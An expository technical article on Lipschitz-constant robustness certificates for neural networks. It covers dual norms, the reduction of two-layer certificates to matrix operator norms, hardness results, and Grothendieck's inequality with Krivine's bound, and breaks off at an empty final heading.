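# When robustness certificates can be accurate in any dimension: operator norms, Banach-space geometry and hardness results

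## What is a robustness certificate, and what would make its accuracy independent of dimension?

A robustness certificate guarantees that, for a particular input, no change smaller than a stated size can alter the class that a trained classifier outputs. Researchers became interested in such guarantees in the early 2010s, after they found adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network misclassifies even though they differ imperceptibly from ordinary images or recordings. Many defences followed, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually held up against the attacks of their day until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakened them. A certificate covers every perturbation smaller than the stated size, including those that nobody has tried.

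Many certificates depend on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so practitioners use upper bounds, and a bound ten times too high makes the guaranteed radius ten times too small. For some ways of measuring a perturbation, an efficient method can keep the overestimate below a fixed factor regardless of the input dimension, but there is good reason to think that no efficient method can do this for others. The geometry of normed spaces, a part of functional analysis, explains the difference.

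### From margin to radius

Let x be the input, a vector of m numbers such as pixel values, and let δ be the perturbation added to it. The ℓr norm of δ, written ‖δ‖r, is the r-th root of the sum of |δi|^r. For r = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, for r = 2 it is Euclidean length, and for r = ∞ (the limiting case) it is the largest change to any single number. The perturbations with norm at most ε form a set called a ball, though it is round only for r = 2. It is a cube for r = ∞ and a diamond-like body with corners on the axes for r = 1. An ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once, whereas an ℓ1 ball limits the total change to ε, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. Most attacks in the literature use ℓ∞ or ℓ2, according to *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022).

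A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its margin at an input x is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. A large margin does not by itself guarantee robustness, because a small change to the input can eliminate it. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image-recognition network, around one CIFAR-10 image, where it falls from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. Certifying robustness therefore also requires knowing how fast the margin can shrink.

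Call the predicted class c and a rival class j, and let g be the score of c minus the score of j. The Lipschitz constant of g under ℓr perturbations is the smallest number L for which |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖r at every x and every δ. The rival can overtake only after g has fallen from its present value to zero, and g falls by at most L for each unit of perturbation. So the perturbation must have size at least g(x)/L. Repeating this for every rival and keeping the smallest result gives

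certified radius = minimum over j of (score of c − score of j) / Lj.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal guarantees of this sort for individual inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng and colleagues, 2018) then derived the version above for general ℓr norms, without requiring a differentiable classifier. Some authors use one constant L for the whole vector of scores, measuring both inputs and scores in the ℓr norm. The bound must then allow for a perturbation that lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up at the same time, so the radius becomes the margin divided by 2^(1−1/r)·L, as *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li and colleagues, 2019) proves. The factor 2^(1−1/r) is 1 for r = 1, √2 for r = 2 and 2 for r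 = ∞.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang et al., 2022) shows that this is the largest radius that can be certified from the margin and L alone, because the margin could shrink as fast as L allows in the direction of the nearest rival class. But the network's outputs may change much more slowly around x than elsewhere, and the decision boundary then lies beyond the certified radius.

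Any error in L must be an overestimate, which only reduces the certified radius, because an underestimate produces a false certificate. Brau and colleagues identify the power method as a common source of underestimates. This iterative procedure approaches the largest singular value of a weight matrix from below, so stopping it early understates L. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER estimates the constant from gradients at randomly sampled points near the input, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists it as an estimate that yields no formal certificate. Even a sound certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius, so the usual score, certified robust accuracy, counts only test inputs that the classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius.

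The main attraction of these certificates is that they take little computation. If a network's designers fix its Lipschitz constant in advance, the network delivers a certificate in a single forward pass. By contrast, exact verification of a network with ReLU units (which pass positive values through and replace negative ones by zero) is NP-complete, a term explained below. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, needs many evaluations, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. But the Lipschitz approach has not carried over to every architecture. Dot-product attention, the core of the transformer architecture behind language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

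### Dual norms and the linear case

The Lipschitz constant of a linear classifier has an explicit formula. Let g(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where w holds one weight per input coordinate. A perturbation δ changes g by ⟨w, δ⟩, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all δ of size at most 1. This maximum is itself a norm of w, called the dual norm; *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it for an arbitrary norm. The dual of ℓr is ℓr*, where 1/r + 1/r* = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual.

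The pairing follows from the attacker's best move under each norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best move shifts every input by ε in the direction that lowers g, which reduces g by ε times the sum of the |wi|, or ε‖w‖1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best move is parallel to w and reduces g by ε‖w‖2. Under an ℓ1 budget, the best move changes only the input with the largest |wi| and reduces g by ε‖w‖∞. If w = (3, −4) and the lead is g(x) = 7, the dual norms are 7, 5 and 4, and dividing the lead by each gives a radius of 1 in ℓ∞, 1.4 in ℓ2 and 1.75 in ℓ1. All three radii are exact; the ℓ∞ perturbation (−1, +1), for instance, brings g to zero.

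For a network, the gradient of g replaces w and varies with the input. Wang and colleagues therefore write the Lipschitz constant as the largest value of ‖∇g(x)‖r* over all inputs x. The gradient is measured in the dual norm, so certifying against ℓ∞ perturbations means bounding the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

### What "dimension-free" describes

Suppose an algorithm returns a number U between L and K·L. The smallest K for which this holds on every network that the algorithm accepts is its approximation factor. Since U is at most K·L, the margin divided by U is at least 1/K times the margin divided by L, which is the radius that the exact constant would certify.

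The factor K is dimension-free if the same K works for networks of every size. For networks with one hidden layer and ℓ∞ perturbations, Wang and colleagues use Grothendieck's inequality, a theorem of functional analysis, to obtain such a K below 1.783. They approximate the formal Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant that lets each hidden unit's slope vary independently. The certified radius is therefore at least 56% of the radius that the formal constant would certify, however many inputs the network has.

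The radius itself can still shrink as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) showed this with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the weights have average magnitude a, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change the output by as much as ε·a·m, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs m. They used this to explain why high-dimensional models are easy to fool. If the margin and the average weight stay fixed, going from 784 inputs to 150,528 makes the ℓ∞ radius 192 times smaller, even though the formula for the radius is exact at both sizes and so has an approximation factor of 1. A dimension-free method can likewise return a tiny radius for a fragile network, but the share of the true radius lost to approximation does not grow with the number of inputs.

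### The cost of changing the norm

The obvious alternative to designing a method for ℓ∞ is to convert an ℓ2 bound into an ℓ∞ bound. This is attractive because the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is just the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and much of the work on networks with a known Lipschitz constant is about keeping that value at or below 1.

The conversion rests on an elementary fact. A vector of m numbers satisfies ‖δ‖2 ≤ √m·‖δ‖∞, with equality when all its entries have the same magnitude. If g has constant L2 under ℓ2 perturbations, then √m·L2 is a valid constant under ℓ∞ perturbations, and the certificate it gives is sound. It may also be very small:

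| Input | m | Overestimate, at worst (√m) | Share of the radius left, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale image | 784 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | about 55 | 1.8% |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | about 388 | 0.26% |

These are worst cases, and the linear classifier shows when they occur. If w puts equal weight on k of the m inputs and zero weight on the rest, the conversion overestimates the ℓ∞ constant by a factor of √(m/k). With m = 784 pixels, this factor is 1 when all of them are used, 2 when 196 are used, and 28 when only one is used. Telling which case applies requires bounding the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which was the original problem. A linear model doesn't need the conversion, since ‖w‖1 can be computed in one pass over the weights, but there is no such shortcut for a network.

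In the other direction, an ℓ∞ constant is also valid for ℓ2 perturbations, because ‖δ‖∞ never exceeds ‖δ‖2, but it can be too large by the same factor of √m. Wang and colleagues describe conversion between norms as loose and of no practical use, and cite several experiments in which techniques for one norm failed to carry over to another despite claims that they should in theory. Luo and colleagues still list extending certificates to other norms among the open challenges of 2026.

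### Relaxation, rounding and hardness

A dimension-free factor usually comes from a semidefinite relaxation, and the classic example is Max-Cut. This problem asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Each vertex i gets a number xi, equal to +1 or −1 depending on its group. An edge between i and j then contributes (1 − xi·xj)/2, which is 1 if the groups differ and 0 otherwise. Trying all the assignments takes exponential time. The relaxation replaces each number with a unit vector in a space of many dimensions, and each product with an inner product. The relaxed problem is convex, and solvers can handle it in polynomial time to any desired precision. It still allows every original assignment, so its optimum is an upper bound on the largest cut.

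Rounding the relaxed solution to a cut shows how far the relaxed optimum can exceed the largest cut. A random plane through the origin splits the vertices into two groups, according to the side on which their vectors fall. If an edge joins two vertices whose vectors are at an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, and the edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation. For every angle, the first quantity is at least 0.8786 times the second. Summing over edges shows that the expected size of the random cut is at least 0.8786 times the relaxed optimum, so some cut is at least that large. The relaxed optimum therefore exceeds the largest cut by at most 14%. This bound does not depend on the number of vertices, because the comparison is made edge by edge. A certificate needs only the upper bound, so the rounding is used to prove that the bound is good and does not have to be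 carried out on an actual network.

Complexity theory addresses whether a better factor is possible. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nearly all researchers expect that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP). Luo and colleagues recount that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general. A problem that is NP-hard to solve exactly may still have excellent approximations, but hardness-of-approximation results limit how good they can be, by showing that even an answer within a certain factor is NP-hard to find. For Max-Cut, *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, gives this limit as a ratio of 16/17, or about 0.941. As of August 2026,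 no one had shown, assuming only P ≠ NP, whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a ratio between 0.8786 and 0.941.

Theorists cover such gaps with stronger assumptions, three of which matter for matrix norms. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks of constraints that each link two variables, where fixing the value of either variable leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Khot conjectured that, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network in which some assignment satisfies almost all the constraints from one in which every assignment violates almost all of them. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, including Max-Cut, it is NP-hard to approximate the optimum even slightly better than the semidefinite relaxation does.

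The conjecture may now have been proved, although most papers on the subject treat it as unproved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was fairly confident that the proof is genuine, but reported that almost no human had yet understood it. If the proof is correct, hardness results that assumed the conjecture become ordinary NP-hardness results.

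The Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is the assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a graph where some small group of vertices has nearly all its edges inside the group from a graph where every group of that size has nearly all its edges going outside. The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but a proof of the conjecture would not by itself prove the hypothesis.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In 2026, a few weeks after the Unique Games release, OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The claimed algorithm counts the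 satisfying assignments in subexponential time, again with a Lean proof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. A group under Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams took on the job of verifying it. Impagliazzo and Paturi were among those who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. A refutation would not affect NP-hardness results, since subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time. Lower bounds that rest only on the hypothesis would lose their support, but they could still be true.

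## How does certifying a two-layer network become a matrix-norm problem?

A two-layer network has one layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output, which it computes as

f(x) = uσ(Wx + b).

The matrix W has n rows, one for each hidden unit, and m columns, one for each input. The vector b holds a bias for each unit, u is a row of n output weights, and the activation function σ acts on each unit separately. For a classifier, u is the row of output weights for the predicted class minus the row for the rival class, so f equals the lead g from the previous section up to a constant.

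### The gradient and its free slopes

Let wi be row i of W, and let zi = ⟨wi, x⟩ + bi be what unit i receives before σ acts. A small shift δ of the input changes zi by ⟨wi, δ⟩. The unit's output then changes by σ′(zi)⟨wi, δ⟩, and f changes by ui times that. Summing over the units gives the gradient:

∇f(x) = Σ σ′(zi)·ui·wi = Ay, with A = Wᵀdiag(u) and yi = σ′(zi).

Column i of the m × n matrix A is wi multiplied by ui. The input x affects the gradient only through the slopes y. A ReLU unit has slope 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, and smooth activations such as softplus have slopes between 0 and 1.

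The true Lipschitz constant under ℓr perturbations is the largest value of ‖Ay‖r* over the slope vectors y that actual inputs produce. Finding out which slope vectors those are is the difficult part, because it depends on how the n hyperplanes zi = 0 divide up the input space. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, avoided the question for ℓ∞ perturbations by allowing every y in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, whether or not any input produces it. The resulting maximum is the formal Lipschitz constant, which Wang and colleagues define for general norms:

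formal constant = maximum of ‖Ay‖r* over all y in [0,1]ⁿ.

This upper bound on the true constant does not depend on the biases or the input x, so the same computation can be used for every test image. Swapping the predicted class and the rival class only changes the sign of A, so a ten-class network needs 45 computations, one for each pair of classes.

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) derives the same bound for networks of any depth but assumes a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. For two layers, a direct argument also covers ReLU. When a ReLU unit's input moves from z to z′, its output changes by s(z′ − z) for some s between 0 and 1. Collecting these factors for all the units into a vector s in the cube gives f(x + δ) − f(x) = ⟨As, δ⟩, which is at most ‖As‖r*·‖δ‖r by the definition of the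 dual norm.

### Why only the corners matter

The maximum always occurs at a corner of the cube, where every slope is 0 or 1. If all the slopes but one are fixed, the norm ‖Ay‖r* is a convex function of the remaining slope, so it is largest at an endpoint of that slope's interval. We can therefore move the slopes to endpoints one at a time and reach a corner without reducing the norm. Wang and colleagues prove that the maximum occurs at a corner for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) use the convexity argument for the Euclidean case in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, but it works for any norm.

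Computing the formal constant therefore means choosing a subset of the columns of A whose sum is as long as possible. This problem, called Longest Vector Sum, is older than its connection with neural networks. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, list applications in clustering, signal processing and political analysis. There are 2ⁿ subsets, or more than 10⁷⁷ for 256 hidden units.

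Exact computation is easier when the network has few inputs. The vectors Ay form a convex body called a zonotope, and its farthest point from the origin is one of its vertices. Das and colleagues note that a zonotope built from n vectors in m dimensions has on the order of n^(m−1) vertices, and that known exact algorithms essentially list them all. This is practical for two or three inputs but not for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image. They also prove that, for every rational r strictly between 1 and ∞, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to m if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Exact computation is therefore unrealistic for images at these values of r, which include r = 2.

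### A network with two hidden units

Consider f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Both output weights are 1, so the columns of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cube of slopes has only four corners:

| Slopes y | Gradient Ay | ℓ∞ norm (r = 1) | ℓ2 norm (r = 2) | ℓ1 norm (r = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
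| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The formal constant is 2 in all three cases. It is also the true constant here, since both units are on at x = (1, 0) and the gradient there is (2, 0). At that input f equals 2, so the certified radius is 2/2 = 1. This radius is exact for each of the three norms, because the nearest point where f reaches zero is the origin.

The usual quick bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For r = ∞, a perturbation of size 1 can change each hidden unit's input by at most 2, and changing each hidden output by at most 1 can change f by at most 2. The product is 4, so the certified radius at (1, 0) falls to 0.5. The bound is too high because it assumes both hidden units' inputs can change by 2 at once. The sum x1 + x2 changes by 2 only if x1 and x2 both move by 1 in the same direction, which leaves x1 − x2 unchanged. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1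 + √2, or about 2.41. For r = 1 and r = 2, the product of the layer constants is exact on this network, but Latorre and colleagues describe it as loose and overly pessimistic in general.

### From the formal constant to an operator norm

The operator norm ‖A‖∞→r* is the largest value of ‖At‖r* over vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. By the same convexity argument, the maximum is reached at a vector whose entries are all −1 or +1. The formal constant is the maximum of the same expression when each entry of t is a slope of 0 or 1.

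Despite this difference, ‖A‖∞→r* is a sound bound because the cube [0,1]ⁿ lies inside [−1,1]ⁿ, but it can be too high by a factor of 2. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units might have A = [1, −1]. The largest sum of a subset of columns then has size 1, while t = (1, −1) gives ‖At‖ = 2.

Wang and colleagues remove this loss by adding one column to the matrix. Let e be the vector of n ones, and write the slopes as y = (t + e)/2, where each entry of t is −1 or +1. Then Ay = (At + Ae)/2, so the formal constant is half the largest value of ‖At + Ae‖r*. This is not yet an operator norm, because Ae stays fixed while t varies. So give Ae a sign of its own, τ = ±1, and maximize ‖At + τAe‖r* over both t and τ. The extra freedom does not raise the maximum. If the best choice has τ = −1, reversing the signs of t and τ together turns the vector into its negative, which has the same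 norm, and now τ = +1. Since At + τAe is the matrix [A, Ae] applied to the vector (t, τ), the result is

formal constant = ½·‖[A, Ae]‖∞→r*.

In the two-unit example, Ae is (2, 0). Adding the three columns (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0) gives (4, 0), whose norm is 4 for every r, and half of that is 2, as before. Wang and colleagues write out the identity for r = ∞ and r = 2. It requires only that the norm is convex and that a vector and its negative have the same norm, so it holds for every r and for norms outside the ℓr family.

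### From an operator norm to the formal constant

The translation also works in the other direction. Take any matrix A and place its negative beside it, to form [A, −A]. The slopes for this wider matrix come in two blocks, y and y′, and the matrix sends them to Ay − Ay′ = A(y − y′). As y and y′ range over [0,1]ⁿ, their difference takes every value in [−1,1]ⁿ and no others. Therefore

formal constant for [A, −A] = ‖A‖∞→r*.

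Das and colleagues state the same fact as an identity between zonotopes. A two-layer network has the matrix [A, −A] if it has 2n hidden units, the columns of [A, −A] are their input weights, and every output weight is 1. So every ∞→r* norm is the formal constant of some two-layer network.

These two identities let us apply results about matrix norms to certificates. If an algorithm approximates ∞→r* norms within a factor K, running it on [A, Ae] and halving the answer bounds the formal constant within the same factor. Conversely, an algorithm that approximates every formal constant within K also approximates every ∞→r* norm within K, using [A, −A]. So if approximating the norm within K is NP-hard, approximating the formal constant within K is too. A constant hardness factor carries over unchanged. A factor that grows with the number of columns changes slightly, because [A, −A] has twice as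 many columns as A, but an almost polynomial factor remains almost polynomial.

Wang and colleagues describe the formal problem for a general r as "essentially" the ∞→r* norm problem, and the two identities make that exact. For r = ∞, they proved hardness differently, by building from any matrix a network whose formal constant is twice the matrix's cut norm. They define the cut norm as the largest sum of entries obtainable by choosing some rows and some columns. The [A, −A] construction is shorter, and it transfers any known hardness result for the ∞→r* norm, at any r, to the formal problem.

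### Certificates for a single input

A certificate for one input x only needs to bound how fast f changes near x. Raghunathan and colleagues bound the change in f by integrating its gradient along the straight line from x to x + δ. If ‖∇f‖r* is at most L throughout the ball of radius ε around x, then a perturbation δ inside that ball changes f by at most L‖δ‖r. This bound holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of ε and the lead divided by L.

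Within the ball, zi moves by at most ε‖wi‖r*. If that is too little to change its sign, the slope of a ReLU unit stays at 0 or at 1. More generally, each slope lies in some interval from li to hi, which may be narrower than [0,1]. Latorre and colleagues handle this by stretching each interval back to [0,1]. The problem can also go straight into matrix form. Let ci be the midpoint of the interval and di half its width, so that y = c + diag(d)t with the entries of t between −1 and 1. The argument with the extra sign then gives

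local formal constant = ‖[A·diag(d), Ac]‖∞→r*.

Setting every ci and di to ½ recovers the earlier formula. A unit whose slope is fixed has di = 0, so its column becomes zero and it contributes only to Ac. If the slopes of k units are not fixed, there are 2ᵏ corners to check instead of 2ⁿ, so an exact answer is possible when k is small.

The formula also covers other activations. The slope of a sigmoid lies between 0 and ¼, so its formal constant is the ReLU value divided by 4. A unit that computes the absolute value of its input has slopes from −1 to 1, so c = 0 and d = e, and the formal constant is ‖A‖∞→r*. In each case, an algorithm that approximates the norm within a factor of K also approximates the certificate within a factor of K. The local problem is no easier in the worst case, because a slope interval may be all of [0,1].

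In the two-unit network, a local bound can certify a larger radius than the global one. At x = (0, 2) the first unit receives 2 and the second receives −2, and f equals 2. The global ℓ2 constant is 2, which certifies a radius of 1. But no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than √2 can change the sign of either unit's input, so the gradient stays at (1, 1), which has length √2. The local bound therefore certifies a radius of 2/√2 = √2, about 1.41. This radius is again exact, because f is zero at (−1, 1), which is √2 away from x.

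### The exact case r = 1

For ℓ1 perturbations the dual norm is ℓ∞, so ‖Ay‖r* is the size of the largest entry of the gradient. Entry j is the sum of Aji·yi over the hidden units. It is largest when yi = 1 wherever Aji is positive and yi = 0 elsewhere, which gives the sum of the positive entries in row j. The opposite choice gives the smallest value, the sum of the negative entries. The formal constant is the largest of these 2m sums in absolute value, and computing it takes one pass through the matrix. In the two-unit example, the row (1, 1) gives 2 and 0 and the row (1, −1) gives 1 and −1, so the constant is 2.

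Different rows may need different slopes, but this causes no conflict because only one row has to attain the maximum. For r = ∞, however, ‖Ay‖1 adds the absolute values from all the rows, so the problem is difficult because a single choice of slopes has to work for all the rows at once.

The shortcut works only for the formal constant. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing the true Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard for every r, including r = 1.

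### General p→q norms and duality

In ‖A‖∞→r*, the ∞ comes from the cube of slopes and does not depend on the attacker. The attacker's norm determines only the second exponent, r*, through duality. Two-layer networks with a single output therefore lead only to norms of the form ∞→q.

Other pairs arise when the output is a vector. Suppose a linear map x ↦ Mx reconstructs an image from sensor readings. If each reading may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, the ℓ∞ norm is the natural measure of the perturbation, whereas ℓ2 may be the natural measure of the error in the image. In general, for perturbations in ℓp and output errors in ℓq, the Lipschitz constant of the map is the operator norm

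‖M‖p→q = the largest value of ‖Mx‖q / ‖x‖p over nonzero x,

which Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, study for all pairs.

Every such norm equals another one, for the transposed matrix. The ℓq norm of Mx is the largest value of ⟨v, Mx⟩ over vectors v with ‖v‖q* ≤ 1, because ℓq* is the dual of ℓq. So ‖M‖p→q is the maximum of ⟨v, Mx⟩ over both x and v. But ⟨v, Mx⟩ equals ⟨Mᵀv, x⟩, and maximizing this over x first gives ‖Mᵀv‖p*. Hence

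‖M‖p→q = ‖Mᵀ‖q*→p*.

Each algorithm or hardness result for one pair of exponents thus also applies to a second pair. For example, ‖M‖p→∞ is the largest ℓp* norm of any row of M, and Bhattiprolu and colleagues list it as an easy case. By duality, ‖M‖1→q is equally easy, because it is the largest ℓq norm of any column.

By duality, ‖A‖∞→r* = ‖Aᵀ‖r→1, which expresses the same quantity in terms of the attacker's perturbation δ. The matrix Aᵀ = diag(u)W maps δ to the weighted shifts ui⟨wi, δ⟩ at the hidden units, and the norm is the largest sum of their absolute values that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. This sum is a convex function of δ, so when the attacker's ball has corners, at least one of them maximizes it. The ℓ1 ball has 2m corners, each of which changes a single input, and an algorithm can try them all. The ℓ∞ ball has 2ᵐ corners. The ℓ2 ball has no corners, so every point on its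 surface is a candidate.

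## Why does a constant factor suffice for ℓ∞ perturbations?

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the gradient is measured in the ℓ1 norm, so the formal constant of a two-layer network is half the ∞→1 norm of the matrix [A, Ae]. Computing ∞→1 norms exactly is NP-hard. Alon and Naor showed that even approximating them within some fixed factor slightly above 1 is NP-hard, as Braverman, Makarychev and colleagues (2011) recount in *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Smaller than Krivine's Bound*. But a semidefinite relaxation approximates the norm within a factor of 1.79 for matrices of every size, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

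### From signs to vectors

Let A be any matrix with m rows and n columns. Its ∞→1 norm is a maximum over signs:

‖A‖∞→1 = maximum of Σ Aij·xi·yj over all xi, yj equal to −1 or +1.

For fixed y, the best xi is the sign of entry i of Ay, and the sum then equals ‖Ay‖1. As for Max-Cut, the relaxation puts unit vectors in place of the signs:

SDP(A) = maximum of Σ Aij·⟨ui, vj⟩ over all unit vectors ui, vj.

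Only the inner products matter. They form a square matrix X with m + n rows, ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. A solver can again find the maximum in polynomial time, and SDP(A) is never smaller than the norm.

The relaxation's value can be larger than the norm. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For signs, the sum is at most |y1 + y2| + |y1 − y2|, which is 2 for every choice of y1 and y2, so the norm is 2. For unit vectors, the sum is at most ‖v1 + v2‖ + ‖v1 − v2‖ in Euclidean norm. The squares of these two terms always add up to 4, so their total is largest when both equal √2, which happens when v1 and v2 are perpendicular. The maximum is therefore 2√2, or about 2.83, and the relaxation overestimates this norm by a factor of √2.

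Grothendieck's inequality is the theorem that this overestimate has a universal limit. There is a number K such that

SDP(A) ≤ K·‖A‖∞→1

for every real matrix A, however many rows and columns it has. Alexander Grothendieck proved it in 1953 in the language of tensor products of Banach spaces, and Lindenstrauss and Pełczyński later gave the matrix version. The smallest K that works is the Grothendieck constant K_G. The example above already shows that K_G is at least √2.

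### Rounding with a random hyperplane

To limit the ratio from above, we turn the optimal vectors back into signs and measure the loss. Draw a random vector g with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, let xi be the sign of ⟨g, ui⟩ and let yj be the sign of ⟨g, vj⟩. As in the Max-Cut argument, two vectors at an angle θ receive different signs with probability θ/π. The expected value of xi·yj is therefore 1 − 2θ/π. Since ⟨ui, vj⟩ = cos θ and arcsin(cos θ) = π/2 − θ, this gives

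E[xi·yj] = (2/π)·arcsin⟨ui, vj⟩.

In the 2 × 2 example, three of the optimal inner products are 1/√2 and the fourth, which goes with the entry −1, is −1/√2. Their arcsines are ±π/4, so each of the four terms contributes ½ on average. The expected total is 2, the exact norm.

Comparing edge by edge is enough for Max-Cut because every edge contributes a non-negative amount. This can fail for a general matrix, which has entries of both signs, so large terms may cancel. The function (2/π)·arcsin t shrinks a small t by a factor of about 2/π, or 0.64, but leaves t = 1 unchanged. Suppose that some entries of A contribute +1 in total through nearly perpendicular vectors, while the others contribute −0.8 through vectors that point the same way. The relaxed value is 0.2, but the expected sum after rounding is about 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16, which gives no information about the norm.

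One remedy is to solve the identity for the inner product. Write Mij for the expected value of xi·yj. Then ⟨ui, vj⟩ = sin(πMij/2), and the sine has a power series in Mij. The k-th power of Mij is the expected value of a product of signs too: draw k independent hyperplanes and multiply the k signs that each vector receives. So the sum of Aij·Mij^k lies between −‖A‖∞→1 and ‖A‖∞→1 for every k. Adding up the absolute values of the sine's coefficients gives

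SDP(A) ≤ (π/2 + (π/2)³/3! + (π/2)⁵/5! + …)·‖A‖∞→1 = sinh(π/2)·‖A‖∞→1.

This already proves the inequality with K = sinh(π/2) ≈ 2.301. *The real Grothendieck constant*, an entry in an online catalogue of mathematical constants, gives this value as Grothendieck's original upper bound.

### Cancelling the arcsine

Krivine obtained a much better constant in 1977 by changing the vectors before rounding them. Suppose we can find new unit vectors ui′ and vj′ such that

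⟨ui′, vj′⟩ = sin(c·⟨ui, vj⟩)

for some constant c between 0 and π/2. If we round these vectors instead, the arcsine undoes the sine, and the expected value of xi·yj is exactly (2c/π)·⟨ui, vj⟩. Every term now shrinks by the same factor, so cancellation between terms does no harm. The expected value of the whole sum is (2c/π)·SDP(A). Some choice of signs must do at least as well as the average, and none can exceed the norm, so

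SDP(A) ≤ (π/2c)·‖A‖∞→1.

A larger c gives a better bound, so the remaining question is how large c can be.

The new vectors come from tensor powers. The k-th tensor power of u, written u⊗k, lists all products of k coordinates of u; for u = (a, b) and k = 2 it is (a², ab, ba, b²). Its useful property is that ⟨u⊗k, v⊗k⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩^k. Now recall the series

sin(ct) = ct − c³t³/3! + c⁵t⁵/5! − …

We form ui′ by joining the lists √c·ui, √(c³/3!)·ui⊗3, √(c⁵/5!)·ui⊗5 and so on. We form vj′ from vj in the same way, but put a minus sign in front of every second list to match the alternating signs of the series. The inner product of ui′ and vj′ is then the series with t = ⟨ui, vj⟩.

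The lengths then determine c. The minus signs disappear on squaring, so every new vector has squared length

c + c³/3! + c⁵/5! + … = sinh c.

For unit vectors this must equal 1, which gives c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.8814. Hence

K_G ≤ π/(2·ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.782.

The joined lists are infinitely long, but rounding requires only m + n vectors with the right inner products. These are sin(c·t) between a ui′ and a vj′, and sinh(c·t) between two u′ vectors or two v′ vectors, where t is the inner product of the corresponding original vectors. A standard matrix factorization finds such vectors in at most m + n dimensions.

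Krivine's rounding achieves the same factor on every matrix, but it can do worse than plain hyperplane rounding on a particular matrix. In the 2 × 2 example, its expected total is 0.561 × 2√2, or about 1.59, while plain hyperplane rounding reached 2.

Neither m nor n appears in the result. The vector g has as many coordinates as the vectors it rounds, but the signs of ⟨g, u⟩ and ⟨g, v⟩ depend only on the projection of g onto the plane containing u and v. This projection is a two-dimensional Gaussian whatever the dimension of the surrounding space, so the expected product of the signs depends only on the angle between u and v. The condition sinh c = 1 does not involve the matrix. The entries Aij enter only when we sum the terms, and expectations add even though the signs depend on one another. By contrast, converting an ℓ2 bound to an ℓ∞ bound can lose a factor of √m.

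### The guarantee for a two-layer network

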